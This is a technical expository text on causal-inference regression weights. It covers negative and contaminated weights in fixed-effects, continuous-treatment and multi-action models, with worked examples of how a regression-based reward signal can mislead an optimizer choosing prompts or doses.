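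In the two-branch example, suppose a coin toss decided which branch adopted the tool first, and suppose for now that the tool's effect in a given branch and month doesn't depend on when the branch adopted it. A's effect in month 3 has a weight of −1/2 if A goes first and +1/2 if B does. Averaged over the toss, the weights for month 3 cancel and each branch's effect in month 2 has a weight of 1/2, so no sign reversal is possible on average.

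The cancellation depends on that temporary assumption. If the effect grows from 1 to 4 with experience, the estimate is −0.5 whichever branch goes first, so averaging over the toss does not change it. Random assignment also does not help if the regression misrepresents the assignment probabilities. In the prompt example, even if staff had drawn lots within each difficulty level, the straight line would still have given hard queries a negative weight. The reply is best read as a reason to randomize and then use the known probabilities, which a company that controls its own software can often do.

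Kitagawa, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Nonlinearity in Dynamic Causal Effects*, a comment on the paper by Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, make a different objection, that the pattern of effects needed for a negative weight to reverse the sign may be implausible. They prove that negative weights are harmless if the analyst can pair each negatively weighted case with a positively weighted one that has the same effect and at least as much weight, subject to a technical condition on the pairing, because the estimate then equals another weighted average with no negative weights.

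Both examples would pass under the right restriction. If the tool's effect stayed constant after adoption, branch A's weights of 1 and −1/2 would combine into +1/2. If the detailed prompt helped medium and hard queries equally, their combined weight would be 95/111. Kitagawa and colleagues do not claim that such conditions are common. Economic theory may justify them for a question about interest rates, but it is hard to see what would justify them for thousands of machine-written prompts whose effects nobody has studied. Kitagawa and colleagues also doubt that an estimate of this type, even a well-behaved one, is directly linked to a policy decision, because its weights depend only on how the data arose.

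### How often the sign changes in published studies

To measure how much negative weights distort estimates in practice, Hull searched 16,094 records from ten economics journals and replicated 1,430 specifications from 116 papers, with help from AI agents. In all of these studies, units adopted a yes-or-no action at different dates. Hull compared the two-way fixed effects estimates with those from two newer estimators that avoid negative weights. One, here called DiD averaging (after difference-in-differences), compares each group of adopters with units that have not yet adopted and averages the results. The other, imputation, fits the unit and period constants to untreated observations only and uses them to predict the treated units' outcomes without the action.

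| | DiD averaging | Imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,205 | 1,254 |
| Correlation with two-way fixed effects estimates | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Estimates that change sign | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Average increase in standard error | 40% | 9% |
| Probability of a significant estimate with the wrong sign | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The sign changes in 12.0 to 14.9% of comparisons, but many of these estimates are close to zero, where noise alone can flip the sign. Only about 3 to 4% of comparisons have both a change of sign and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates. To separate noise from real disagreement, Hull fitted a statistical model of the underlying estimands. It implies that the estimands have opposite signs in 11.8% of cases for DiD averaging and 6.0% for imputation.

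The bottom row of the table, the most relevant to someone acting on a result, gives the probability that the two-way fixed effects estimate is significantly different from zero and has the opposite sign to the newer method's estimand. A more flexible version of Hull's model raises the figure for imputation from 0.7% to 1.8% and leaves the other figure at 2.4%. These are shares of all comparisons, including the many with no significant result, so the share among significant results must be higher. For the newer estimators, the risk of a significant estimate with the wrong sign is about 0.25%.

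Negative weights did little damage in this sample, mostly because they were small. In the median specification without separate effects for each period, about 8% of treated observations had a negative weight, but they made up only 1.4% of the total absolute weight. Disagreements were concentrated where the negative share was high. As expected from theory, the sign changed more often when a larger share of units had the action from the start. For DiD averaging, a 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 7.3-point increase in the rate of sign changes.

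The newer methods also have limitations that are easy to overlook. In the example of the two branches, both branches have the tool in month 3, so neither method can estimate an effect for that month. Both methods would correctly estimate the effect of 1 for branch A in month 2, but they would not show how the benefit grows.

Hull concludes that negative weights may be a less serious problem in practice than in theory, but takes no position on whether the rates are low enough to ignore. The evidence supports this conclusion for studies like those in the sample. Some of the disagreement may also have other causes, such as a failure of parallel trends, which would affect the newer estimators too.

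To keep the comparisons clean, Hull excluded specifications with control variables that change over time, separate trends for each unit, several actions, varying amounts of an action, or interactions between the action and subgroups. The comparisons also leave out instrumental variables, nonlinear models, and cases in which a few clusters of observations dominate the estimate. Because every paper was published in a journal and had usable data, the sample provides little evidence about regressions that nobody reviewed. Among papers from 2021 or later, after the problem had become well known, the rate of sign changes for DiD averaging was 16 percentage points lower than among earlier papers. Greater awareness may explain the drop, though Hull cannot rule out other changes in research practice.

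### Positive weights do not make a test reliable

Checking for negative weights takes a few lines of code and no outcome data, but *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (Halkiewicz, 2026) shows that passing the check does not guarantee reliable statistical tests from a two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regression. A test at the 5% level should reject a true value 5% of the time. If the regression estimates a differently weighted average from the one the analyst wants, the test rejects the true value of the analyst's average more than 5% of the time.

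Halkiewicz takes the equally weighted average over all treated observations as the target and measures how far the regression's weights $w$ lie from equal weights $u$. With $N_1$ treated observations, the measure is

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{N_1}\,\lVert w - u \rVert.$$

The gap between the regression's estimand and the target can be at most $\Gamma$ times the standard deviation of the effects. For the two branches, $\Gamma$ is about 1.87 and the effects of 1, 4 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the limit is 2.65. The estimand is −0.5 and the target is 2, so the actual gap is 2.5, close to the limit.

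A test's error rate depends on the size of this gap relative to the standard error. A gap of about 0.65 standard errors doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, the highest rate Halkiewicz allows. The procedure estimates how much the effects vary, then checks whether the gap would stay within that limit if the variation were arranged in the worst possible way.

| Study | Units | Treated observations with negative weights | Verdict on the conventional test |
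|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wages and teenage employment | 2,284 counties | None | Not certified |
| Property tax records in Brazil | 2,840 municipalities | 17.3% | Not certified |
| Self-defence laws and homicide | 50 states | None | Certified if effects follow a simple additive pattern; otherwise inconclusive |
| No-fault divorce and family distress | 49 states | 1.2% | Inconclusive |

The minimum wage study exceeds the threshold even though none of its weights are negative and its coefficient of −0.037 is not far from the equally weighted average of −0.052. With more than two thousand counties, its standard error is small, and the lower confidence limit for the worst-case gap is 0.79 standard errors. The published finding may still be right, because it came from a more robust method and Halkiewicz describes a worst case that the true effects may not reach.

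Halkiewicz concludes that neither the presence nor the absence of negative weights determines whether a test is adequate. The minimum wage study proves that a test can be inadequate without negative weights. The applications give less support to the claim that a test can be adequate with them, because no study with negative weights passed. That claim rests on the formula, in which a very small negative weight adds little to $\Gamma$.

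If the effects stay the same as the log grows, the standard error shrinks but the gap does not, so the test gets steadily worse. This happens whether or not any weights are negative.

### Why a search can do worse than the published record

A researcher who reports one coefficient with a negative weight has an error of a certain size. An optimizer that chooses among many actions by that coefficient will systematically choose badly for the negatively weighted group. Suppose engineers try three changes to the plain prompt, each with its own log and each with the propensities of the earlier example, so that the weights are the same every time:

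| Change to the prompt | Effect on easy queries | Effect on medium queries | Effect on hard queries | Average effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| Checklist | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Length limit | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | +0.34 |

The estimates rank the three changes in the reverse of their true order, so the optimizer picks the length limit, which worsens results on hard queries and doesn't improve results on any queries. A wider search would find changes that harm hard queries even more, and those changes would get even higher scores.

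This failure cannot occur when the weights are nonnegative and the same for every candidate. A candidate that does at least as well as another in every group then scores at least as high, by the same reasoning that preserves signs. This is probably the best argument for requiring nonnegative weights when optimizing against the score. The guarantee no longer holds if the candidates' logs, and therefore their weights, differ.

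Picking the highest score is sometimes less dangerous. In Hull's data, the estimands from two-way fixed effects and DiD averaging have a correlation of 0.91, and most pairs that differ in sign have values near zero. If a search drew its candidates from a similar population, nearly all the top scorers would have positive effects, and fewer than 2.4% would have the wrong sign.

The high correlation depends on how much the true effects differ. Hull's sample ranges from village elections to nuclear power plants, and the effects have a standard deviation of about 0.2, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The estimates in Hull's model imply a typical gap of about 0.09 between the two estimands. A search over variants of one prompt compares much more similar candidates. If their true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the gaps stayed at 0.09 and were unrelated to the true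 effects, only about a quarter of a candidate's lead over the average score would reflect a difference in true effects.

Those gaps need not stay at 0.09 either. Effect models built for searching usually include amounts of an action, several actions at once, and effects that vary with context, all of which Hull left out. Curved formulas for amounts can create additional negative weights, and when there are several actions, the estimate for one can include part of another's effect. No comparable survey has measured how often either problem changes a sign.

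## What is estimated when the action is an amount?

Doses, discounts and the number of worked examples in a prompt are amounts. An effect model usually gives an amount a single slope, the extra outcome per extra unit. If the true response is a curve, the fitted slope is a weighted average of the curve's slopes at different amounts. If the model of how the amounts arose is correct, none of the weights is negative. The weights are largest at the average amount and fall to zero at the extremes.

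This is useful to an analyst who wants to know whether larger amounts tend to help. It is much less useful to an optimizer, which responds to a positive slope by choosing the largest amount allowed, where there is usually very little logged data.

### Deriving the weights

Leave the context aside for now, and assume that the amounts in the log were as good as random. Let $r(d) = E[Y(d)]$ be the response curve, the average outcome if everyone received the amount $d$. Its slope $r'(d)$ is the marginal effect, the gain per unit from a slight increase at $d$. With unlimited data, a regression of the outcome on the amount gives

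$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r(D), D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}.$$

To find the weights, build the curve up from small steps. A case with amount $D$ has passed every level $t$ below $D$ and gained $r'(t)$ at each. If $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest amounts, then

$$r(D) = r(a) + \int_a^b 1\{D \ge t\}\, r'(t)\,dt,$$

where $1\{D \ge t\}$ is 1 for cases that received at least $t$ and 0 for the rest. Putting this into the formula for the slope gives

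$$\beta = \int_a^b \omega(t)\, r'(t)\,dt, \qquad \omega(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(1\{D \ge t\}, D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \frac{P(D \ge t)\,\big(E[D \mid D \ge t] - E[D]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}.$$

The last expression cannot be negative, since cases that received at least $t$ have an average amount no lower than the overall average. The weights also add up to one, because the response $r(d) = d$ has a slope of 1.

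The hump shape occurs because raising $t$ removes cases from the group $D \ge t$. The covariance rises while $t$ is below the mean, because the removed cases have below-average amounts, and falls once $t$ is above the mean, because they then have above-average amounts. At either end, every case is on the same side of $t$, so the covariance is zero.

Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, derived the result for regressions of household spending on income. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller prove it under much weaker conditions, which allow amounts without an upper limit, amounts that take only a few values, and individual responses that jump at a threshold.

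Yitzhaki objected that the slope depends heavily on high-income households. This is compatible with weights that peak at the mean, because high incomes are spread over such a wide range that their small weights add up. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, about 61% of the weight falls on incomes in the top tenth. A formula from Henri Theil, which *Theil Interpretation of Regression* (Heckman, 2023) dates to 1950, shows why high incomes matter so much. The regression slope is the average of the slopes between all pairs of cases, weighted by the squared distance between their amounts, so a pair eight units apart counts 64 times as much as a pair one unit apart.

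### Finding the weights in a log

The weights depend only on the amounts, so an analyst can compute them before looking at any outcomes. The weight at level $t$ is the coefficient from regressing the indicator $1\{D \ge t\}$ on the amount. To get the total weight between two levels, the analyst raises every amount below the lower level to that level, reduces every amount above the upper level to that level, and regresses the result on the original amount. The coefficient is the total weight.

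Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller recommend always plotting these weights, and they plot them for several measures of surprise changes in American government spending. Two of the measures give roughly symmetric weights. Two others, which capture news about future defence spending, put much more weight on increases than on cuts, largely because of one enormous value in the third quarter of 1950, just after the Korean War began. Estimates based on those two measures mostly describe the effects of rapid military build-ups and provide very little evidence about the effects of cuts.

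A small log can have the same problem. Here staff varied the number of worked examples in a prompt at random:

| Worked examples | Share of log | Correct answers | Change per added example, from the row above | Weight on that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | | |
| 1 | 30% | 66% | +6 points | 10.2% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | +4 points | 14.4% |
| 8 | 10% | 58% | −2 points | 75.4% |

The slope is about −0.32 points per example, so an optimizer would remove all the examples. With no examples, 60% of answers are correct, compared with 70% with two examples and 64.6% under the staff's existing practice. A tenth of the log determines three-quarters of the estimate. The weights are still hump-shaped, since no single step between two and eight examples gets more weight than the step from one to two, but there are six of those steps.

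Nobody tried three to seven examples. Yu (2026) shows in *Identification and Estimation of Optimal Continuous Treatment Effects* that the regression slope is still a weighted average when the log has such gaps, but the data identify only the difference between the endpoints of each gap. The log shows that eight examples do worse than two, but accuracy might fall steadily between them or reach 80% at four. Yu points out that the method moves extrapolation into the assumed response curve rather than removing it. The best number of examples may therefore depend on what happens inside the gap, even though the average slope does not.

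### When amounts follow a normal distribution

The weights are simplest when the amounts follow a normal distribution. Measure them in standard deviations from their mean, so that $D$ is standard normal with density $\varphi$. Since $\varphi'(t) = -t\varphi(t)$,

$$\omega(t) = \int_t^\infty s\,\varphi(s)\,ds = \varphi(t).$$

The weight at each amount then equals the share of cases at that amount, so the regression slope is the average marginal effect, $\beta = E[r'(D)]$. This result is known as Stein's lemma.

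With other distributions, some cases count more than others. Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2023), in *Optimally weighted average derivative effects*, work out how much more:

| Distribution of amounts in the log | Weight of a case with amount $a$ |
|---|---|
| Normal | The same for every case |
| Gamma (positive, with a long right tail) | Proportional to $a$ |
| Beta (between 0 and 1) | Proportional to $a(1-a)$ |
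| Student's t with $\nu$ degrees of freedom (heavy tails on both sides) | Proportional to $1 + a^2/\nu$ |

With gamma-distributed doses, a patient on twice the dose gets twice the weight. The total weight on very high doses still falls to zero, because so few patients receive them.

### Why a good average can mislead an optimizer

No weight is negative, so the slope has the right sign if more always helps. The weights are also the same for every outcome, so an analyst can compare the effect of prompt length on accuracy with its effect on cost, since both estimates average over the same amounts.

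Now let an optimizer choose the amount. In the log, $D$ is standard normal, and the true response is

$$r(d) = 2d - d^2,$$

which rises until $d = 1$ and falls after that. The marginal effect is $2 - 2d$, and its average over the log is 2. The regression therefore converges to a slope of 2, a perfectly correct average marginal effect. Used as a reward signal, it scores each amount at $2d$, which has no maximum.

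If the largest permitted amount is 3, the optimizer chooses 3. The signal predicts a gain of 6 over an amount of zero, but the true change is $6 - 9 = -3$. The best amount is 1, with a gain of 1, so the regret is 4. The result is also worse than continuing the logged behavior, which has an average outcome of −1.

Standard checks would not reveal much. The straight line accounts for two-thirds of the variation in expected outcomes, and with 10,000 cases and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 1, its slope has a standard error of about 0.03. But only about 14 cases have amounts above 3, and that range gets 0.13% of the weight. The small standard error measures the precision of the average slope across the logged cases, not the precision of the estimated response at 3.

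The sign of the slope correctly indicates whether one kind of small policy change would help. Suppose a manager makes larger amounts slightly more common by multiplying the frequency of each amount $d$ by $e^{\epsilon d}$ and rescaling so that the total stays at 100%. For small $\epsilon$, the average outcome changes by $\epsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(r(D), D)$, so the change helps if and only if the slope is positive. For a yes-or-no action, this multiplies the odds by a common factor, which is the small change for which the overlap-weighted effect was the right guide.

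In the normal example, the change is equivalent to raising everyone's amount by $\epsilon$, and the average outcome improves by $2\epsilon - \epsilon^2$. The gain is largest at $\epsilon = 1$ and falls to zero at $\epsilon = 2$. A search that maximizes the linear signal goes past both points unless some limit keeps it near the logged amounts.

### A curve can do worse than a line

Adding a squared term fully corrects the problem in the last example, because the true response there is quadratic. When the true response has some other shape, the squared term can introduce negative weights, and the sign guarantee then no longer holds.

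Keep $D$ standard normal and regress the outcome on $D$ and $D^2$. The two are uncorrelated, so the coefficient on $D$ is still $E[r'(D)]$. The coefficient on $D^2$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(r(D), D^2)/2$, and applying Stein's lemma twice turns this into $E[r''(D)]/2$, where $r''$ is the rate at which the marginal effect changes. The fitted curve then has the following slope at $d$:

$$E[r'(D)] + d\,E[r''(D)] = E[(1 + dD)\,r'(D)].$$

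The right-hand side is again a weighted average of true marginal effects, but the weight $1 + dD$ is negative for some cases whenever $d$ is not zero. At $d = 2$, the weight is negative for every case with an amount below −0.5, and these cases make up 31% of the log.

The response $r(d) = 1 - e^{-d}$ always rises but flattens out. Since $E[r'(D)] = e^{1/2} \approx 1.649$ and $E[r''(D)] = -1.649$, the fitted slope is $1.649(1 - d)$, which is zero at $d = 1$ and negative beyond that.

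| Amount | True gain over zero | Gain predicted by the line | Gain predicted by the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 3.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 4.95 | −2.47 |

An optimizer that maximizes the quadratic signal stops at 1, although more is always better. The line greatly exaggerates the gains but leads to the right choice, the largest amount allowed. The quadratic goes wrong because the response is steepest at low amounts, and the sharp bend there determines the curvature of the whole fit, including above 1, where the true response is nearly flat.

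The quadratic also fits the log better, accounting for 87% of the variation in expected outcomes, compared with 58% for the line. An analyst who chose the better-fitting model would therefore get the worse policy.

Each term added to the polynomial changes the recommended amount, even though the log is the same. For the same response, the slope of a cubic fit is $0.824(1-d)^2$, which is never negative, so the optimizer again goes to the upper limit. A quartic fit turns down at about 2.26. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller state that their result for the quadratic extends to polynomials of any fixed order.

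They think modelling the curve makes sense when its shape is the object of study, and that a line is the more robust choice for a single summary of marginal effects. Optimization requires the shape, so this advice doesn't provide a safe default for it. With enough data, a flexible estimate of the whole curve would get both examples right at amounts with plenty of cases in the log. Beyond the observed amounts, the prediction depends on the formula, and more data from the same range won't correct it.

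### When the usual amount depends on the context

In most logs the amount depends on the context. Doctors give heavier patients larger doses, and shops give some customers larger discounts. If the residual regression predicts the usual amount, $e(X) = E[D \mid X]$, correctly, its slope converges to

$$\beta = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)\,\beta(X)]}{E[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)]},$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the slope within context $x$, itself a hump-weighted average of the marginal effects there. The formula therefore averages twice, first over amounts within each context and then over contexts. The second set of weights extends the overlap weights to amounts.

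Because these weights are variances, they grow with the square of the spread. A retailer might have equal numbers of new and loyal customers, with discounts that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for new customers and 2 for loyal ones. New customers then get 25 times the weight. If each extra point of discount raises profit by $1 on a new customer and lowers it by $3 on a loyal one, the estimate is +$0.85 per point. The plain average is −$1, so raising every customer's discount by the same amount would lose money.

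Hines and colleagues compare the two averages in a simulation where the marginal effect depends on the context but not on the amount. The plain average marginal effect is 0.5, but the residual regression converges to about 0.36.

Conditioning on context also changes what counts as extrapolation. Within each context, the hump peaks at the usual amount. A dose that is common in the log overall may never have been given to a light patient, in which case the log contains no direct evidence for applying the fitted slope to light patients at that dose. Checking that the optimizer stays within the overall range of amounts would not detect this extrapolation.

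As with yes-or-no actions, a wrong model of the amount can make weights negative. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller give a formula for the case where the effect is linear in the amount within each context and the regression has the right form for outcomes at an amount of zero. If $p(x)$ is the fitted prediction of the amount, a context's weight is proportional to

$$E[D^2 \mid X = x] - p(x)\,e(x) = \mathrm{Var}(D \mid X = x) + e(x)\,(e(x) - p(x)).$$

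If the usual amount is 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the weight turns negative once the prediction exceeds 10.1. An error of just over 1% is enough because the amounts are far from zero relative to how much they vary.

### What recent work recommends

Papers on continuous treatments mostly recommend the residual regression as a summary, and are fairly careful about what the summary is for. Hines and colleagues prove that when outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, the regression's slope has the smallest large-sample variance in a broad class of weighted average marginal effects. They recommend it for exploratory analysis, and consider such averages most appealing when data are scarce or when nobody plans a specific intervention. The second condition does not hold when a policy will set the amount, because that is a specific intervention.

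The paper also compares the residual regression with a version that gives every context equal weight, using records of 1,732 patients taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The outcome is INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. With sample splitting, the residual regression estimates that each extra milligram per week raises INR by 0.0019, with a standard error of 0.0006. The equal-weight version gives 0.0013, with a standard error of 0.0009. A cruder calculation of the equal-weight version gives 0.091, with a standard error of 0.126, because it divides by estimated variances that can be close to zero.

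These estimates would make a poor reward signal for choosing doses. Taken literally, the first implies that an extra 100 milligrams per week, roughly three times a typical dose, would raise INR by only about 0.2, but an overdose of warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors adjust each patient's dose until INR reaches a target range, which probably explains why dose and INR are so weakly related in the records.

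In *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, Liu, Liu and Xu (2025) criticize the common practice of fitting a linear interaction between the action and one context variable without stating what the coefficients are meant to estimate. They advise defining the target first and then estimating it with more flexible methods, including double machine learning. When the action is an amount, their target is the average marginal effect among cases with a given value of that variable, at the amounts those cases actually received. This average can show who would gain from a slightly larger amount, but not how much larger the amount should be.

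Yu develops an estimator for outcomes whose noise varies with the amount. It gives more weight to amounts with less noisy outcomes, which improves precision but may move the average further from the amounts a policy would choose. Splitting the amount into "high" and "low" is common but doesn't solve the problem either. Hines and colleagues note that methodologists discourage it, partly because it is unclear what intervention "high" describes.

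Unmeasured confounding needs a separate check. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) derives limits on how far such confounding could move an average marginal effect, and extends them to weighted averages with known, nonnegative weights. These limits do not cover the error from extending a slope to new amounts.

To choose an amount, an optimizer needs the response curve, at least over the range it may choose from. Yu describes estimating the full curve as statistically demanding, with estimates that improve slowly as data accumulate. This difficulty is the main reason researchers settle for a single average slope, but that average barely constrains the best amount. With standard normal amounts, the responses $2d$ and $2d - d^2$ both have an average slope of 2, yet the best amount is the upper limit of the range for the first and 1 for the second.

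## What goes wrong when several actions are estimated together?

An optimizer usually compares several candidate actions, and the obvious way to score them is to fit one effect model with a separate coefficient for each action. If effects vary with context, each coefficient can include part of the other actions' effects. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, call this contamination. Contamination can make a harmful action look helpful even when the choice of action was as good as random within each context and the analyst predicts outcomes and actions perfectly.

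### Two actions that help nobody

Suppose a company has tested two changes to its standard prompt, action 1 and action 2, on two equally common groups of queries. Each query received one of the two actions or the standard prompt, which serves as the control.

| Group | Control | Action 1 | Action 2 | Effect of action 1 | Effect of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40% | 40% | −0.1 | −1 |
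| Second | 40% | 10% | 50% | −0.1 | 0 |

Neither action helps on any query, but the residual regression converges to estimated effects of +0.138 for action 1 and −0.388 for action 2. A policy that maximizes this estimated reward uses action 1 on every query, which lowers the average outcome by 0.1 relative to the control.

The error comes from how the regression separates the two actions. It first subtracts each action's propensity, as before. A query that had action 2 cannot also have had action 1, so the two residuals are negatively correlated within each group. The regression removes this correlation by predicting action 1's residual from action 2's and subtracting the prediction. The correct slope is −0.67 in the first group and −0.20 in the second, but the regression uses −0.43 for both.

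Queries that had action 2 should now have no influence on action 1's coefficient, but each has a residual of −0.14 in the first group and +0.11 in the second. Because the residual is negative in the first group, the regression treats that group's action 2 queries partly as controls for action 1. Those queries did very badly, so action 1 looks good by comparison.

Reversing the signs of these numbers gives the regression's implied probabilities that a query with action 2 also had action 1, which are 14% in the first group and −11% in the second. The true probability is zero in both. The straight line's prediction of 110% was a similar error, but the propensity model was wrong in that case, while both propensities are exactly right here.

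### Deriving the contamination

Let $D$ be the list of action indicators, $e(X)$ the list of propensities and $\tau(X)$ the list of conditional effects, each with one entry per action. The subtraction that worked for a single action still works:

$$E[\,Y - m(X) \mid X, D\,] = (D - e(X))'\,\tau(X).$$

Let $V(X)$ be the covariance matrix of the indicators given the context. It has $e_k(1-e_k)$ on the diagonal and $-e_j e_k$ elsewhere. With unlimited data, the regression converges to

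$$\theta^* = E[V(X)]^{-1}\,E[V(X)\,\tau(X)].$$

With one action, this is the overlap-weighted effect. With several, a context $x$ contributes $\Lambda(x)\tau(x)$, where $\Lambda(x) = E[V(X)]^{-1}V(x)$ is a matrix of weights. Averaged over contexts, $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The coefficient for action $k$ is therefore

$$\theta^*_k = E[\Lambda_{kk}(X)\,\tau_k(X)] + \sum_{j \neq k} E[\Lambda_{kj}(X)\,\tau_j(X)],$$

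where the weights in the first term average one and the weights on each other action average zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues prove that the weights on an action's own effects are never negative if each case receives only one action and the propensity model is right. The first term is then a convex average, meaning one with nonnegative weights that average one. The remaining terms are the contamination. Since their weights average zero, some must be negative unless all are zero.

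In the example, the weight matrices for the two groups are

$$\Lambda_{\text{first}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.43 & -0.48 \\ -0.04 & 0.78 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda_{\text{second}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.57 & 0.48 \\ 0.04 & 1.22 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top rows give action 1's coefficient. Its own effects contribute −0.1, and action 2 contributes half of $(-0.476)(-1)$, or +0.238. Action 2's coefficient is not contaminated, because action 1 has the same effect in both groups and the weights on that effect cancel. Action 2's coefficient is −0.388 rather than the plain average of −0.5 only because the second group has more weight.

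Action 1's score therefore depends on how much harm action 2 does. With these propensities, action 1 looks helpful whenever action 2's harm in the first group exceeds 0.42.

Because the contamination weights average zero, the contamination from another action equals the covariance between the weights and that action's effects. It is large only if the weights and effects both vary and are correlated. If every context has the same propensities, the weights do not vary, and each coefficient is the plain average effect. Contamination also disappears if the effects of several prompt features are additive and an experimenter randomizes each feature independently, so that one query can have more than one. Contamination is most likely in a log where staff chose among competing actions according to the context.

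Jiafeng Chen (2024), in *Potential weights and implicit causal designs in linear regression*, proves a converse. Such a regression is guaranteed to compare outcomes under different actions, whatever the outcomes are, only if every propensity is linear in the context variables it includes. Even then, the coefficients are generally contaminated.

### Scoring actions described by a vector

A search over thousands of prompts cannot estimate a separate coefficient for each one, so some systems represent each prompt as a vector $a$ and score it with a linear rule, $\theta'a$. The vector may be a text embedding, which a language model computes so that similar texts get similar vectors. In the formula for $\theta^*$, $V(X)$ is then the covariance matrix of $a$ given the context, and the effects $\tau(X)$ form a gradient, whose entries are the gains from raising each component of $a$ by one unit.

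Using embeddings makes no difference if the log contains only a few prompts. A linear rule can give any three scores to three prompts whose embeddings do not lie on a line. In the example, it would therefore score the two actions at +0.138 and −0.388 relative to the control, as the separate coefficients did. A new prompt whose embedding lay further from the control in the direction of action 1 would score higher than action 1.

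With many different prompts, the distribution of their vectors determines what the rule estimates. Leave the context aside, and let $r(a)$ be the average outcome if everyone received $a$. If the logged vectors are jointly normal with mean $\mu$, covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and density $\varphi$, then $\nabla\varphi(a) = -\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)\varphi(a)$. Integrating by parts gives

$$E[\nabla r(A)] = -\int r(a)\,\nabla\varphi(a)\,da = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r(A)),$$

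and the right-hand side is the vector that least squares converges to. The fitted vector therefore equals the average gradient, with no contamination between components. This is Stein's lemma for vectors. *Estimating Stochastic Linear Combination of Non-linear Regressions Efficiently and Scalably* (2020) uses it to work out what least squares recovers from a nonlinear outcome.

The linear rule ranks actions correctly in one special case, when the true response is an increasing function of a single linear score, $r(a) = f(w'a)$. Every gradient then points in the direction of $w$, and so does the fitted vector. The model still misestimates the size of the gains.

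When the components aren't jointly normal, the coefficient on one can include part of another's effect. Suppose staff drew prompts at random with zero, one or two worked examples, equally often. Prompts with zero or one example averaged 200 words and those with two averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 50 words within each group. The first example raises accuracy by 10 points, the second adds nothing, and every extra 100 words adds 1 point. A regression of accuracy on the number of examples and prompt length gives length a coefficient of −1.2 points per 100 words. An optimizer that used this estimate would shorten the prompts, which would lower accuracy.

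This error occurs because accuracy and average length both have curved relationships with the number of examples. As examples are added, accuracy levels off, while average length rises at an increasing rate. The model fits a straight line for examples, so the coefficient on length makes up for part of the missing curvature. If either relationship were linear, length would get its true coefficient of +1. More generally, a component's coefficient is uncontaminated if its average given the other components is a linear function of them, which is always true under joint normality.

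*Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves a related general result. If the true response is linear, a linear model's coefficients don't depend on which actions the log contains. If it is nonlinear, at least two logs with the same true response will give different coefficients, so a linear score for embeddings partly reflects which prompts were tried.

### Normal vectors in different contexts

*Residualised Treatment Intensity and the Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (2025) extends Stein's lemma for a single amount to logs where the amount depends on the context, provided the residual amount is normal. If the response is a polynomial of order $M$, the residual only needs to match the normal distribution's moments up to order $M+1$. *Average Treatment Effect Estimation with Non-binary Instrumental Variables* (2025) gives a version of Stein's lemma that holds within each context and divides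 the residual by its variance in that context.

That division matters for vectors because the residual regression uses one average covariance matrix for all contexts. Suppose half of all queries are technical and half are casual, and prompts vary in formality and detail. Within each type of query, these two features are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1.

| Query type | Correlation of formality and detail | Effect of formality | Effect of detail |
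|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | +0.8 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Casual | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |

The average gradient is −0.2 for formality and 0 for detail. The correlations cancel, so the average covariance matrix is the identity, and the fitted coefficient for formality is

$$-0.2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.8 \times 1 + (-0.8) \times (-1)\big) = +0.6.$$

The coefficient for detail is 0. Formal prompts tended to be detailed where detail helped and brief where detail hurt, so the coefficient for formality includes those gains. An optimizer would make every prompt as formal as possible, which lowers the outcome on every query. An analyst might notice this mistake with formality, but the components of an embedding usually have no plain meaning.

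Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also note that, unlike with separate actions, even the weights on a component's own effects can be negative when components are amounts or when a case can have several actions at once. This can happen even if the model of the actions is right.

### How much contamination do real studies have?

Project STAR, an experiment that began in Tennessee in 1985, randomly assigned 11,600 students in 79 schools to a small class, a regular class or a regular class with a teaching aide. The proportions differed between schools, which makes contamination possible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed the test scores of 5,868 kindergarten pupils, measured in percentile points:

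| | Small class | Teaching aide |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | 5.36 | 0.18 |
| Part from the action's own effects | 5.20 | 0.36 |
| Contamination | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Standard error of the contamination | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The contamination is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the effects differed between schools, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points for a small class and 9.1 points for an aide. It is small because the contamination weights in the small-class coefficient had a standard deviation of only 0.14 and a correlation of only 0.10 with the aide's effects. Multiplying 9.1, 0.14 and 0.10 gives about 0.13 points, close to the direct estimate.

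Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also rearranged the estimated school effects to make contamination as large as possible. Contamination then reached about 1.7 points in either direction for small classes and 1.5 for aides. The worst arrangement would still have left the small-class estimate clearly positive, but the contamination for aides would have been much larger than the estimate itself.

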